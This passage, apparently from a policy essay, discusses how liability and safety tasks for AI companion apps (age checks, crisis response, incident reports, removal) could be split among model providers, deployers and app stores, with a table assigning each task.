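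Tsoy also finds that if the law moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and neither side invests more in safety. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes a ban on passing liability down by contract, but this would not prevent the problem, because the provider could still pass on the cost through its prices.

But this result assumes that deployers bear the losses from accidents. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, which damages the agency's reputation. A companion app may instead profit from a user who cannot stop talking to it. A deployer may also be unable to pay, as the bankruptcy of Character Technologies shows. In that case, whether the provider is also liable matters a great deal to an injured family.

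In Qian and colleagues' model of competition between deployers, policies that encourage competition on quality always benefit consumers, while policies that encourage competition on price help only when computing or preparing data is expensive. They measure the benefit as consumer surplus, the value that customers get beyond what they pay. This is a poor measure for companion apps, because someone who happily pays $10 a month for a companion that isolates them from their friends would count as better off. They also assume that deployers retrain the AI on the provider's servers, whereas a simple wrapper mainly adds a system prompt.

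None of the three models includes an app store, so they offer no evidence on Meta's proposal.

### Dividing the work by task

Dividing responsibility by task avoids holding one company responsible for things it cannot control. Partnership on AI takes this approach in its guidance for open models. It asks app developers to build filters for their own products, and asks both providers and app developers to monitor misuse. It lists Apple's App Store as part of the supply chain but gives app stores no task, which is a significant gap for companion apps.

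The table applies the same approach to companion apps.

| Task | Who is able to do it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | The app store or operating system for apps; the deployer for websites | Parents who enter the right age, and deployers that act on it |
| Crisis response | The deployer | A model that responds safely to suicidal users |
| Character design | The deployer | Clear rules from the provider on manipulation and romance |
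| Model limits | The provider; for open-weight models, the maker before release and whoever runs the model afterwards | Examples of failures from deployers |
| Incident reports | The deployer for single cases; the provider for patterns across apps | The name and version of the model, and enough of the chat to understand the failure |
| Removal | The provider or host for the model; the store for the app; card networks for payments to a website | Prompt notice of serious violations |

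Crisis response needs both a safe model and a well-designed app. If a user writes that they want to die, the model's training affects whether the first reply is safe. The deployer can then stop the role-play, show a crisis line for the user's country and, where the law requires it, alert a parent linked to the account. A provider that receives only the text may not know which country the user is in and has no way to contact the parent.

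Incident reports matter because a deployer may see only one strange conversation. If three deployers report that the same model gave similar advice about fasting, the provider can recognise a problem with the model and correct it for all its customers. Reports should leave out names and other private details where possible, since these conversations can be intimate.

Assigning responsibility also requires knowing which companies are involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering which company controls each layer of an AI system, so that the company in control of the layer where a failure happened can be held liable. Such a register could have settled which model Alilo's toy rabbit used.

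How quickly companies remove a product should depend on how dangerous it is. If a toy discusses sex with children, the provider and the retailer should act immediately and tell each other, because the toy's maker may otherwise switch to another model or sell the toy elsewhere. If a provider is withdrawing its model from a lawful companion for adults, it can give the deployer several weeks' notice. The deployer could use that time to test another model with the same character and memories, and to let users save their conversations in case the replacement doesn't feel like the same companion.
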